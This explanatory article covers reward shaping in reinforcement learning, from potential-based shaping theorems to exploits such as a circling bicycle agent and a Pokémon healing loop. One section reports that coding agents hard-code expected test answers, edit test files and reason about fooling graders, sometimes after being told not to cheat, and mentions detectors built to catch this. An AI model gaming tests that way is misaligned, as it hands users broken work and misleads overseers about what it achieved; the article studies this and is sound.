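# Reward shaping with metric deltas, threshold bonuses and stagnation penalties in reinforcement learning

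## Reward shaping and what it means to exploit it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, set by a rule the designer writes. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way so that the agent learns faster.

The term "reward shaping" comes from animal training. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) gives the example of a lever that releases food. A trainer can wait for the animal to press the lever by accident, or also feed it for approaching the lever so that it learns to press sooner. The risk is that an animal that earns food by approaching has less reason to press.

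Designers often base shaping rewards on a measured quantity, such as a game score or distance covered. They reward the agent for each change in that quantity, add a bonus when it reaches a set level, or apply a penalty when it stops improving.

### An agent that edits a program

Suppose an agent has the job of repairing a program that fails most of its 100 tests. The metric, m, is the number of tests that pass. (All figures for this agent are illustrations, not measurements.)

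The state is everything the agent's next choice can depend on, namely the current program text, the latest test results and the number of edits left. An action is one edit. The episode ends after T edits, and the next one starts from the original broken program. The agent learns by changing its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, for instance trying one kind of fix 70% of the time and another kind otherwise.

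What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the first edit counts in full, while the same reward on the tenth edit counts as 3.9. At γ = 1, timing makes no difference. Because most episodes involve chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

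### Why a single reward at the end is hard to learn from

The obvious reward for this agent is m itself, given once when the episode ends. This reward matches the task closely but is hard to learn from. After 50 edits the agent receives one number, which doesn't show which edits helped and which did damage. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. If each step offers 20 plausible edits, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences. A reward given only when all 100 tests pass is even harder to learn from, because nearly every early episode returns zero and the agent cannot tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one.

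Laud's thesis measures the difficulty by the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. If the horizon is H, the agent can pick a nearly optimal action in a state by looking only at the rewards within H steps of it. Laud analysed a simple algorithm that tries every H-step policy from a state before choosing an action. The bound on its learning time can grow exponentially with H, but it does not depend on the total number of states. The bound grows more slowly in some tasks, such as a grid where the agent moves in four directions and only 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H moves. That is 5 squares for a horizon of 1 and 221 for a horizon of 10. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, but in Laud's experiments with a grid task and a simulated two-legged walker, learning was also faster when the horizon was shorter.

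Reward shaping shortens the horizon over which an agent must look ahead to learn a task. In Laud's notation, the task has a native reward R, the designer adds a shaping reward F, and the agent trains on R + F. The states, the actions and their effects stay the same, so any standard learning algorithm runs on the shaped task without modification. But the agent receives only the sum, so it cannot tell which part of a reward represents the task and which part is guidance.

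Laud proves that an ideal shaping reward exists. It rewards the agent for each change in the best return still available from its current state, which cuts the horizon to a single step and leaves the best policy unchanged. Computing it takes almost as much knowledge as solving the task, so designers use rough substitutes, such as a count of passing tests. Fast learning alone is not evidence that a substitute is good. Laud points out that a designer could attach a very large reward to a randomly chosen action, which would shorten the horizon and quickly teach the agent something useless.

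### Three forms of added reward

Write m for the metric before an edit and m′ for the metric after it, and let a, b and c be positive constants.

- Delta reward: a·(m′ − m)
- Threshold bonus: b when m reaches τ
- Stagnation penalty: −c after k steps without improvement

Here is a short run of the editing agent, which starts with 40 passing tests. The settings are a = 1, b = 5, τ = 50, c = 2 and k = 3.

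| Edit | Tests passing after it | Delta reward | Threshold bonus | Stagnation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 43 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 52 | +9 | +5 | 0 |

Without discounting, the shaped return is 12 + 5 − 2 = 15.

The notation leaves the designer to decide whether the agent gets the bonus again if m falls below 50 and climbs back, and whether "improvement" means beating the previous step or the best value so far. The stagnation penalty also depends on the time since the last improvement, which is not in the program's text. Unless the state includes a counter for this, the agent can get different rewards in situations that look identical to it.

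Any of these terms can be the agent's whole reward or an addition to a task reward, and this choice can determine which policy earns the higher return. For example, suppose two policies each make 50 edits per episode, with γ = 0.9. One patches failing tests one at a time. It reaches 50 passing tests on the fifth edit, but its patches then start to interfere with each other, and it finishes at 55. The other rebuilds the program's structure first, so it doesn't reach 50 until the twelfth edit, but it finishes at 95.

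Suppose the only reward is a one-time threshold bonus of b = 10. Patching earns 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 and rebuilding earns 10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.14. The order is the same for any positive b, because the bonus is discounted less for the policy that reaches the threshold sooner, and the final test count does not affect the return.

A task reward equal to the final m could also be paid on the fiftieth edit. Discounting would multiply it by 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.0057, so a lead of 40 tests would be worth only 0.23. Patching would still earn more than rebuilding, 6.88 to 3.68. But the designer could now weigh the bonus against the task reward, and rebuilding would earn more for any bonus below about 0.67. When shaping is the whole reward, the designer has no separate task reward to weigh the bonus against.

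### A formal definition

An exploit is a behaviour that raises the shaped return while the outcome the designer wanted stays flat or gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the wider phenomenon, reward hacking. They compare two reward functions, one for what the designer truly wants and one, the proxy, that the agent trains on. The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

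J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The formula holds when the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The patching and rebuilding policies are such a pair if final m is the true reward and the bonus of 10 is the proxy. After discounting, rebuilding has the higher true return (0.54 against 0.31), and patching has the higher proxy return (6.56 against 3.14). The everyday notion of an exploit is slightly broader, because the formula requires the true return to fall. An agent that collects more shaping reward for the same final program is exploiting the reward in the everyday sense but does not meet the formal condition.

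Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

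That safety disappears if the robot can act randomly. For example, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The two-room proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner would much prefer the second, which cleans 1.5 rooms on average instead of 0.6.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected return is the sum of each reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to collect it, so it is linear in those counts. Randomizing allows a policy to vary the counts by small amounts, so if two reward functions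 weight them in different proportions, some policy scores higher than another on one function and lower on the other. Keeping only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not prevent this.

If adding a shaping reward changes the ranking of policies, there is some pair of policies for which switching from one to the other raises the shaped return but lowers the original return. Potential-based shaping avoids this under certain conditions because it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

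For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always some informative proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that theorem with a corrected condition, which excludes lists whose visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line. The visit counts of any two policies lie on one line, and the theorem fails for them. A proxy can rank the two in the same order as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, in the reverse order, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it uninformative.

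The definition is a weak predictor of what training will do. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Their condition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. It is therefore easy to prove that a bad pair exists, but for a given shaping term it matters more how much extra reward the bad policy earns and how easily training can find it.

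*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a later and looser definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the bonus meets the correlation condition and patching, which finishes with 55 passing tests, is the best policy under it. Patching is hacking if the reference agent finished with 70 passing tests, but an improvement if it finished with 48. A report of hacking in this sense is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the reference policy.

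### Wrong metric, distorted reward or failed learning

A trained agent can do poor work because the metric is wrong, even if the shaping is not at fault. The editing agent's designer wants a program that works, but m only counts passing tests. An agent can raise m to 100 by hard-coding the expected answers, without repairing anything. Removing every shaping term would not help, because hard-coding the answers would also earn a plain reward for the final m.

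Coding agents behave this way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which agents can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. It uses held-out tests, a check for edited test files and a language model judge to detect cheating. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that hard-code answers and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes after being told not to cheat.

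Current models vary widely in how often they hack rewards. The security company Gray Swan (2026) put the best Anthropic and OpenAI models between 0.7% and 9.5% on a benchmark launched in December. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark measures reward hacking in general, so these rates cannot show how much of it comes from shaping terms.

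In other cases the metric is sound but the shaping distorts it. The patching policy is one example, since final m correctly ranks it below rebuilding and the bonus reverses that order. Another is the racing boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A designer can check for distortion by scoring the trained policies on the metric alone. If the policy with the higher shaped return has the lower final m, the added terms are causing the distortion. This check can't detect a wrong metric, since hard-coded answers score perfectly on it. Detecting one requires evidence from outside the metric, such as a person's review of the code.

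Alternatively, the agent may not have learned. In that case, its program still passes only 41 tests after long training, and its shaped return is as low as its metric. The agent has not exploited the shaping, and it may need more exploration or more shaping.

A failure to learn can look like the result of a distorted reward. For example, an agent may collect the threshold bonus and stay there, although continuing would earn it more under the same shaped reward. The reward ranks the policies correctly, but the agent is stuck at a poor one, which Skalse and colleagues note is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning. A stronger learning algorithm would help this agent, whereas with a distorted reward it would find the exploit sooner.

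## Rewarding the change in a metric

The simplest delta reward is signed, so the agent loses as much reward when the metric falls as it gains when the metric rises by the same amount. If m₀ is the metric at the start of an episode and m_t is its value after step t, the reward for step t is m_t − m_(t−1).

### Why detours and cycles earn nothing

Without discounting, the agent's return over an episode of T steps is

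(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (m_T − m_(T−1)) = m_T − m₀.

When the deltas are added up, each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the last value minus the first. This is a telescoping sum. In the previous section, the editing agent's run went from 40 passing tests to 46, then 43, then 52. Its deltas of +6, −3 and +9 add up to 12, which is 52 − 40.

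An agent can't gain reward by repeating a cycle under this scheme. If it deletes a working function and then restores it, the penalty for the tests it loses cancels the reward for getting them back, so the total is zero however often it does this. Without the penalty, cycles can earn reward. For example, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding toward its goal but not penalized for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

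Since m₀ is the same for every policy, the summed deltas rank policies in the same order as a single reward equal to the final m. The agent now learns after each edit whether that edit helped, but it can still earn the full 60 points by hard-coding the expected answers.

Rewarding the agent at every step for the level of m, rather than the change in m, can teach it to stay just short of the goal. Suppose m is the number of passing tests, an episode ends as soon as all 100 pass, and the agent has 90 passing tests and 30 edits left. Finishing on the next edit earns 100, while making 30 edits that change nothing earns 2,700. Under the delta reward, the agent earns 10 for finishing and nothing for edits that leave m unchanged.

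### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, the cancellation is incomplete. The agent gains m_t at step t, where it counts for γ^(t−1)·m_t, and gives it back one step later, where it counts for only γ^t·m_t. The difference is (1−γ)·γ^(t−1)·m_t. Adding these leftovers over the episode gives

return = −m₀ + (1−γ)·Σ γ^(t−1)·m_t + γ^(T−1)·m_T,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T−1.

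The middle term is a reward for the level of the metric at every step, scaled by 1−γ. The plain delta therefore favours policies that make their gains early and hold them. It also rewards temporary gains. At γ = 0.9, gaining six tests and losing them on the next edit earns 6 − 5.4 = 0.6. In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as m stays bounded, and the plain delta ranks policies exactly as a reward for the level would.

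The patching and rebuilding policies from the previous section show how large the effect can be. Suppose both start from 40 passing tests. Patching gains two tests on each of its first five edits and one on each of the next five, then stays at 55. Rebuilding breaks 30 tests on its first edit and stays at 10 until the twelfth, when it reaches 50. It then gains five tests per edit until it has 95. These are the returns from the plain delta alone, computed for this illustration:

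| Discount factor | Patching | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 44.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.6 | −8.8 |

At γ = 0.9, the loss of 30 tests on the first edit counts in full, but the recovery on the twelfth edit counts at only 31% of its size. Patching therefore gets the higher return, even though it finishes 40 tests lower. At γ = 0.99, discounting is too weak to have this effect, and patching gets the lower return.

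*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (Nasrin, 2026) describes an agent that edits persistence diagrams, which are sets of points that summarise the shape of a dataset. After each edit, the agent can receive the drop in an error measure, J, as its reward. Without discounting, these rewards sum to J₀ − J_T, the total drop in error over the episode. With discounting, they no longer sum to exactly that amount. Nasrin suggests either giving one reward at the end or adding a corrected delta, J − γJ′, where γ is the discount factor and J′ is the error after the edit.

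### The theorem behind the corrected delta

For a metric that should rise, the corrected delta is γm′ − m. The agent gains γ^t·m_t at step t and loses the same amount at step t+1, so the terms again cancel completely, leaving only γ^T·m_T − m₀ over the whole episode. The plain delta equals the corrected delta plus (1−γ)m′, which is the small reward for the metric's level.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this form is safe for any function of the state, whether or not it measures anything useful. They call the function a potential and write it Φ. A shaping reward F is potential-based if

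F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every step from a state s to a next state s′. Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The online notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the result to Porteus in 1975.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the proof in a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation relates this value to the values available in the next state:

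Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ·max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. We subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, we also add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. The subtracted term can go inside the maximum because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′.

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If Q̂ stands for Q* − Φ, the line becomes

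Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ·max Q̂(s′, a′) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. (The undiscounted case also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that yields no further reward, and that the potential there be zero.) Shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change which action is best.

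Klassen adds that the same subtraction works for any fixed policy, so the policy's shaped value from a state is its original value minus Φ of that state. From a given starting point, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and a policy that falls 2 points short of the best still does. Because the ranking of policies stays the same, the original and shaped rewards are not hackable with respect to each other in the formal sense of the previous section.

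### What the necessity half claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward for which adding F makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. F may still be harmless in the designer's own environment. The notes *Inverse RL* explain that the result assumes one can choose the transitions between states freely. *Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse and credits Jenner and colleagues (2022) with a similar one under weaker assumptions.

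Without discounting, a flat reward of 1 per edit isn't potential-based, because a potential-based reward would be Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 for any step that leaves the state unchanged. When every episode lasts 50 edits, the flat reward adds 50 to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the agent can submit its program early, the reward encourages it to delay.

For a single known task, other additions to the reward are safe besides potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. One example is a penalty for an action that no optimal policy takes. Such a penalty can still change the ranking of suboptimal policies, which matters because training usually stops short of the optimum. The designer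 also has to know enough about the optimal policies to be sure they avoid the action, which potential-based shaping does not require.

### The charge for standing still

The corrected delta penalizes edits that change nothing, and, oddly, the penalty is larger when the agent has done better. If m′ = m, the agent receives γm − m, a penalty of (1−γ)m. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for each idle edit is 0.9 at 90 passing tests but only 0.1 at 10.

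An agent that raises the metric from 0 to m in one step immediately receives a reward of γm. If the metric then stays at m forever, the agent receives a penalty of (1−γ)m on every later step. The discounted total of these penalties is also γm, so they exactly cancel the initial reward.

Small improvements can also come out negative. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition for a positive potential: a gain of δ earns less than nothing whenever

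δ < ((1−γ)/γ)·Φ(s).

At 90 passing tests and γ = 0.99, passing one more test earns 0.09. At γ = 0.9, the agent must gain more than ten tests in one edit before the reward turns positive. A negative potential can instead reward edits that don't help. With Φ = m − 100 and γ = 0.9, an edit that leaves the count at 40 passing tests earns 6, and an edit that breaks one of them still earns 5.1. The best policy is the same in each case, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward.

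Some designers avoid this deduction by using the plain delta. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added rewards for an upright body, a set body height and regular joint positions, and compared rewarding the level of each at every step with rewarding its change. They found that the factor γ in the shaping term could make learning unstable, so they dropped it and gave up strict invariance, although the agent still discounted at 0.99. By the identity above, their version adds 1% of the new level to the corrected delta.

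The robot followed the shaping rewards much less closely when it was rewarded for the change in a metric rather than its level. With a target height of 0.60 metres, robots rewarded for the level ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, and those rewarded for the change ran at 0.639. Over ten training runs each, the variance between runs was 0.946 for change, 1.905 for level and 2.025 without shaping. Rewarding the change made learning only marginally faster. Its larger benefit was that results depended far less on the reward weights, which Jeon and colleagues varied from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. When the level rewards were weighted more heavily, the robot ran worse to satisfy them, especially the one for upright posture, because a running torso naturally sways.

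### Where an episode ends

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, summarises the guarantee by saying that the shaped return equals the original return plus a constant. In an endless discounted task the constant is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. An episode that stops after N steps has another leftover. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum:

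shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions help determine the final state s_N, so it can raise its return by ending in a state with a high potential. It keeps this extra reward because the episode ends before a drop in potential cancels it.

Grześ gives an example with two goals, each one step from the starting state, which has a potential of 0. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, the agent receives 1000γ at the first goal and 100 + 10γ at the second. It therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as almost all practical discount factors do.

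The remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever an episode ends, so that the final step subtracts the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but this is not enough because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum. The agent can then still favor episodes where that state has a high potential.

The potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode off, because the state at the cut-off is the last one in that episode. If the same state occurs in the middle of another episode, it can keep its ordinary potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) still lists a zero terminal potential as the one requirement on Φ in tasks with finite episodes.

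With the corrected delta, the editing agent's last edit earns −m, where m is the number of tests passing just before it. An agent that has reached 95 passing tests therefore receives −95 on its last edit. If a task reward for the final m arrives on the same edit, the two roughly cancel. Without a task reward, every policy would have a return of exactly −40, the negative of the number of tests passing at the start, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. The corrected delta can therefore guide an agent toward a goal but cannot define the goal. The plain delta without discounting can do both, because its sum still includes the final m.

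Leaving the terminal potential at m is harmless if the task reward is the final m. The leftover γ^N·m is then γ times the discounted task reward, γ^(N−1)·m, so adding it does not change the ranking of policies. Shaping fails in Grześ's example because the potential and the task reward order the endings differently.

### When the metric is not a function of the state

The cancellation also requires the value of m subtracted at one step to equal the value added at the step before. This holds if m depends only on the state, but it can fail if the designer changes how m is measured partway through an episode.

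Suppose the program passes 40 tests at the start, and the designer replaces the test suite halfway through, when it passes 60 of the old tests but only 45 of the new ones. At the end, it passes 80 of the new tests. If the designer uses the current suite to measure both values in each delta, the agent earns 60 − 40 = 20 before the switch and 80 − 45 = 35 after it. The total is 55, although the metric rose by only 40, from 40 to 80. The extra 15 is the difference between the program's scores on the two suites at the switch, and the agent could increase it by passing old tests in ways that fail the new ones. To remove this extra reward, the designer has to subtract the last value credited, so that the first delta after the switch starts from 60 and the total is 40.

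Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that invariance still holds when Φ changes during learning, as long as this bookkeeping is maintained. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. A metric that depends on the past, such as the best score so far, can serve as a potential only if the state includes that history.

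### How the potential affects learning speed

The theorem covers the policies an agent would settle on after enough training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied what happens during training. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from each action in each state, and fill it with initial guesses before training. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial guesses for state s and training without shaping.

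The proof compares two agents that go through the same experiences. After each step, a standard algorithm called Q-learning moves its estimate by a fraction α of the error

r + F + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The first agent receives F and starts with all its Q-values at zero. The second receives no shaping reward and starts with its Q-values at Φ. Suppose an edit takes the program from 40 to 46 passing tests, with γ = 0.9 and no task reward. Both agents then have an error of 0.9 × 46 − 40 = 1.4, which comes from shaping for the first agent and from the initial Q-values for the second. Both Q-tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction they do so at every later step.

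The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values within a state behaves identically in both cases. This holds for agents that always take the highest-valued action, agents that do so except for occasional random moves, and agents that pick actions with probabilities based on the differences between their values. Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms and suggests that designers with a small, discrete set of states choose the initial values directly instead of using shaping.

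Shaping is thus an initial guess at the values that experience later corrects, and a bad guess can slow learning greatly. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the length of the search grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, initial values that are too high keep this growth polynomial, because the agent prefers actions it has not yet tried.

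In 1999, Ng and colleagues tested shaping on an agent that had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of each square as minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for wasted moves, and used this estimate as the potential. A step toward the goal then earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a step away earns −1.25 − 1 = −2.25. Without shaping, both earn −1, so the agent can't learn which is better until it has found the goal. Ng and colleagues also tried half this potential, and a second grid where the agent had to collect flags in order and the potential depended on the number of flags collected. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains in training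 efficiency as large when the potential suits the task.

The grid potential works because it approximates V*, the best return available from each state. If Φ equals V* exactly, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. This is the ideal shaping that Laud described. But Müller and Kudenko found that even with this potential, agents on a 25 by 25 grid did not converge within 100,000 training steps when their Q-values all started at −1 or +1. Agents that started at zero converged quickly, though their results took longer to settle. If the initial values are above zero, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the optimal one stands out. If they are below zero, the first poor action it tries may look better than all the untried ones.

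Müller and Kudenko's fix adds the constant b/(γ−1) to the potential of every state except the final ones, which adds b to the reward of every step that does not end the episode. The preferences between non-final states stay the same, and the designer picks b to cancel the mismatch with the initial Q-values and any fixed reward per step. On a grid where only the goal paid a reward, with γ = 0.95, the matching b for initial Q-values of −1, 0 and +1 was −0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively. For each initial value, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

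The repair caused a problem when every step carried a reward of −1. With initial values of zero, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers the potential by 20 everywhere except in final states. The last step of an episode then earns an extra 20, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of time. Some runs converged very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. The terminal potentials were zero, following Grześ's rule, so the best policy was still to reach the goal. The stuck agents would have learned that policy eventually, but not within the training budget.

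The constant b also affected how well neural networks learned, although in theory no value of b changes the optimal policy. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, Müller and Kudenko used the pole's angle as the potential. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster and balanced better than agents without shaping, while agents with b above zero consistently scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. The results for each setting are averages over ten training runs.

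Adamczyk and colleagues avoid designing a potential by hand. Their method, Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, uses the highest Q-value in each state as an estimate of how good that state is. It multiplies this estimate by a constant η to get the potential, which it updates as the agent learns. The added reward therefore depends on changes in the agent's own estimate of its return. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that learning with a table of Q-values converges if η lies between −1 and (1−γ)/(1+γ). The potential then settles at η/(1+η) times the optimal values, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

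They tested the method on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting and 10 million steps per run. With the best non-zero η for each game, scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and by more than 100% in five, and fell in six. The aggregate score, on a scale where 100% matches a human player, rose from 45% to 60%. The per-game figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the best of six settings will often beat a single baseline by luck.

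The convergence proof does not cover these runs. At the discount factor of 0.99 used for Atari, the proof limits η to about 0.005, but the smallest positive value that Adamczyk and colleagues tried was 0.5, roughly a hundred times higher. Overall performance was best near η = 2 and declined above that. In a small grid task with an exact table of values, learning was also fastest above the proven limit, at about three times its value, where it took roughly 20% fewer updates.

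## Exploits when gains and losses do not cancel

Designers often change the signed delta in ways that stop gains and losses from canceling. An agent can then earn reward even when the metric ends where it began.

### Paying only for gains

A one-sided delta pays max(0, m′ − m). The agent earns reward when the metric rises and loses nothing when it falls. Without discounting, its return over an episode is

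return = (m_T − m₀) + the sum of all losses.

Each loss gives the agent a chance to earn reward by regaining the lost points. Suppose the editing agent deletes a function that 30 tests depend on and restores it on the next edit. Over 50 edits it can do this 25 times and earn 750, whereas repairing all 60 failing tests earns 60. Discounting shrinks the gap, but at γ = 0.9 the cycle still earns 141, while genuine repairs can earn at most 60.

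The best-known case is the circling bicycle agent from the previous section, which received no penalty for riding away from its goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained it to balance and then ride to the goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

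Later accounts often put these circles around the goal. If the reward depends on getting closer, that version would not pay, because the distance to the goal stays the same all the way round. A circle around the starting point does pay. With a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal on one half and takes it 60 metres farther away on the other. At one point per metre gained, a lap earns 60 points for 188 metres of riding. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points and then stops, so an agent that circles for more than about 3,140 metres does better. (The distances to the goal and the points are illustrative.)

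Klassen illustrates the problem with a short chain of states in which every step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 for each step toward the goal makes a forward step worth 2, while a backward step still earns −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and the agent can repeat it forever. The fix is to use a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, so that a backward step earns −4. Going forward and back then earns −2, as it did before shaping.

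Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if the measure of success is the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Arundel Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* summarises a later version, in which a vacuum cleaner repeatedly cleans up and dumps the same dirt. The amount of dirt cleaned up is a one-sided delta of the floor's cleanliness. Russell and Norvig prefer to measure how clean the floor is, though they note that this is harder than weighing the dirt. A signed delta needs the same measurement, because the designer has to know how much dirt the agent added in order to deduct it.

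### Healing and storage in Pokémon Red

A more recent case comes from Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game in which the player trains a party of up to six creatures and fights battles with them. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the first few hours. They wanted the agents to keep their creatures healthy, so they added a reward for restored hit points (HP), the measure of a creature's health:

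R_heal = 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP

The sum covers the whole party, and the agent receives the reward only when HP rises. There is no penalty for damage, so the delta is one-sided. Restoring one creature from almost no HP to full HP earns nearly 2.5. By comparison, winning an important battle or completing a step of the story earns 2, and visiting a new map square earns 0.005.

Agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave called Mt. Moon. Both creatures have a move that drains the opponent's health to restore their own. Each kept taking health back from the other, so the battles became nearly endless and the agent kept earning rewards for healing. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, where healing earned another reward. These agents averaged 399 heals per episode, compared with 13 for the baseline agents,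 which started with Squirtle. Although 94% reached Mt. Moon, none reached Cerulean City, the next milestone.

In three other set-ups, the agent found a similar exploit in at least one training run in five. It fought wild creatures near the starting town and then had the player's mother heal its party.

Pleines and colleagues also trained agents without the heal reward. The share that reached Cerulean City changed as follows:

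| Agent | With heal reward | Without heal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Squirtle (baseline) | 85% | 91% |
| Squirtle, fast text and no battle animations | 93% | 73% |
| Agent picks its own creature | 75% | 45% |
| Charmander | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% |

With only five training runs per row and large differences between runs, the smaller changes are weak evidence. The reward plainly hurt the Bulbasaur results, but baseline agents visited Pokémon Centers about 19 times per episode with it and almost never without it. A visit sets where the player reappears after the whole party is defeated, so agents that skipped the Centers had to walk back from the starting town after every such defeat, eight to ten times per episode.

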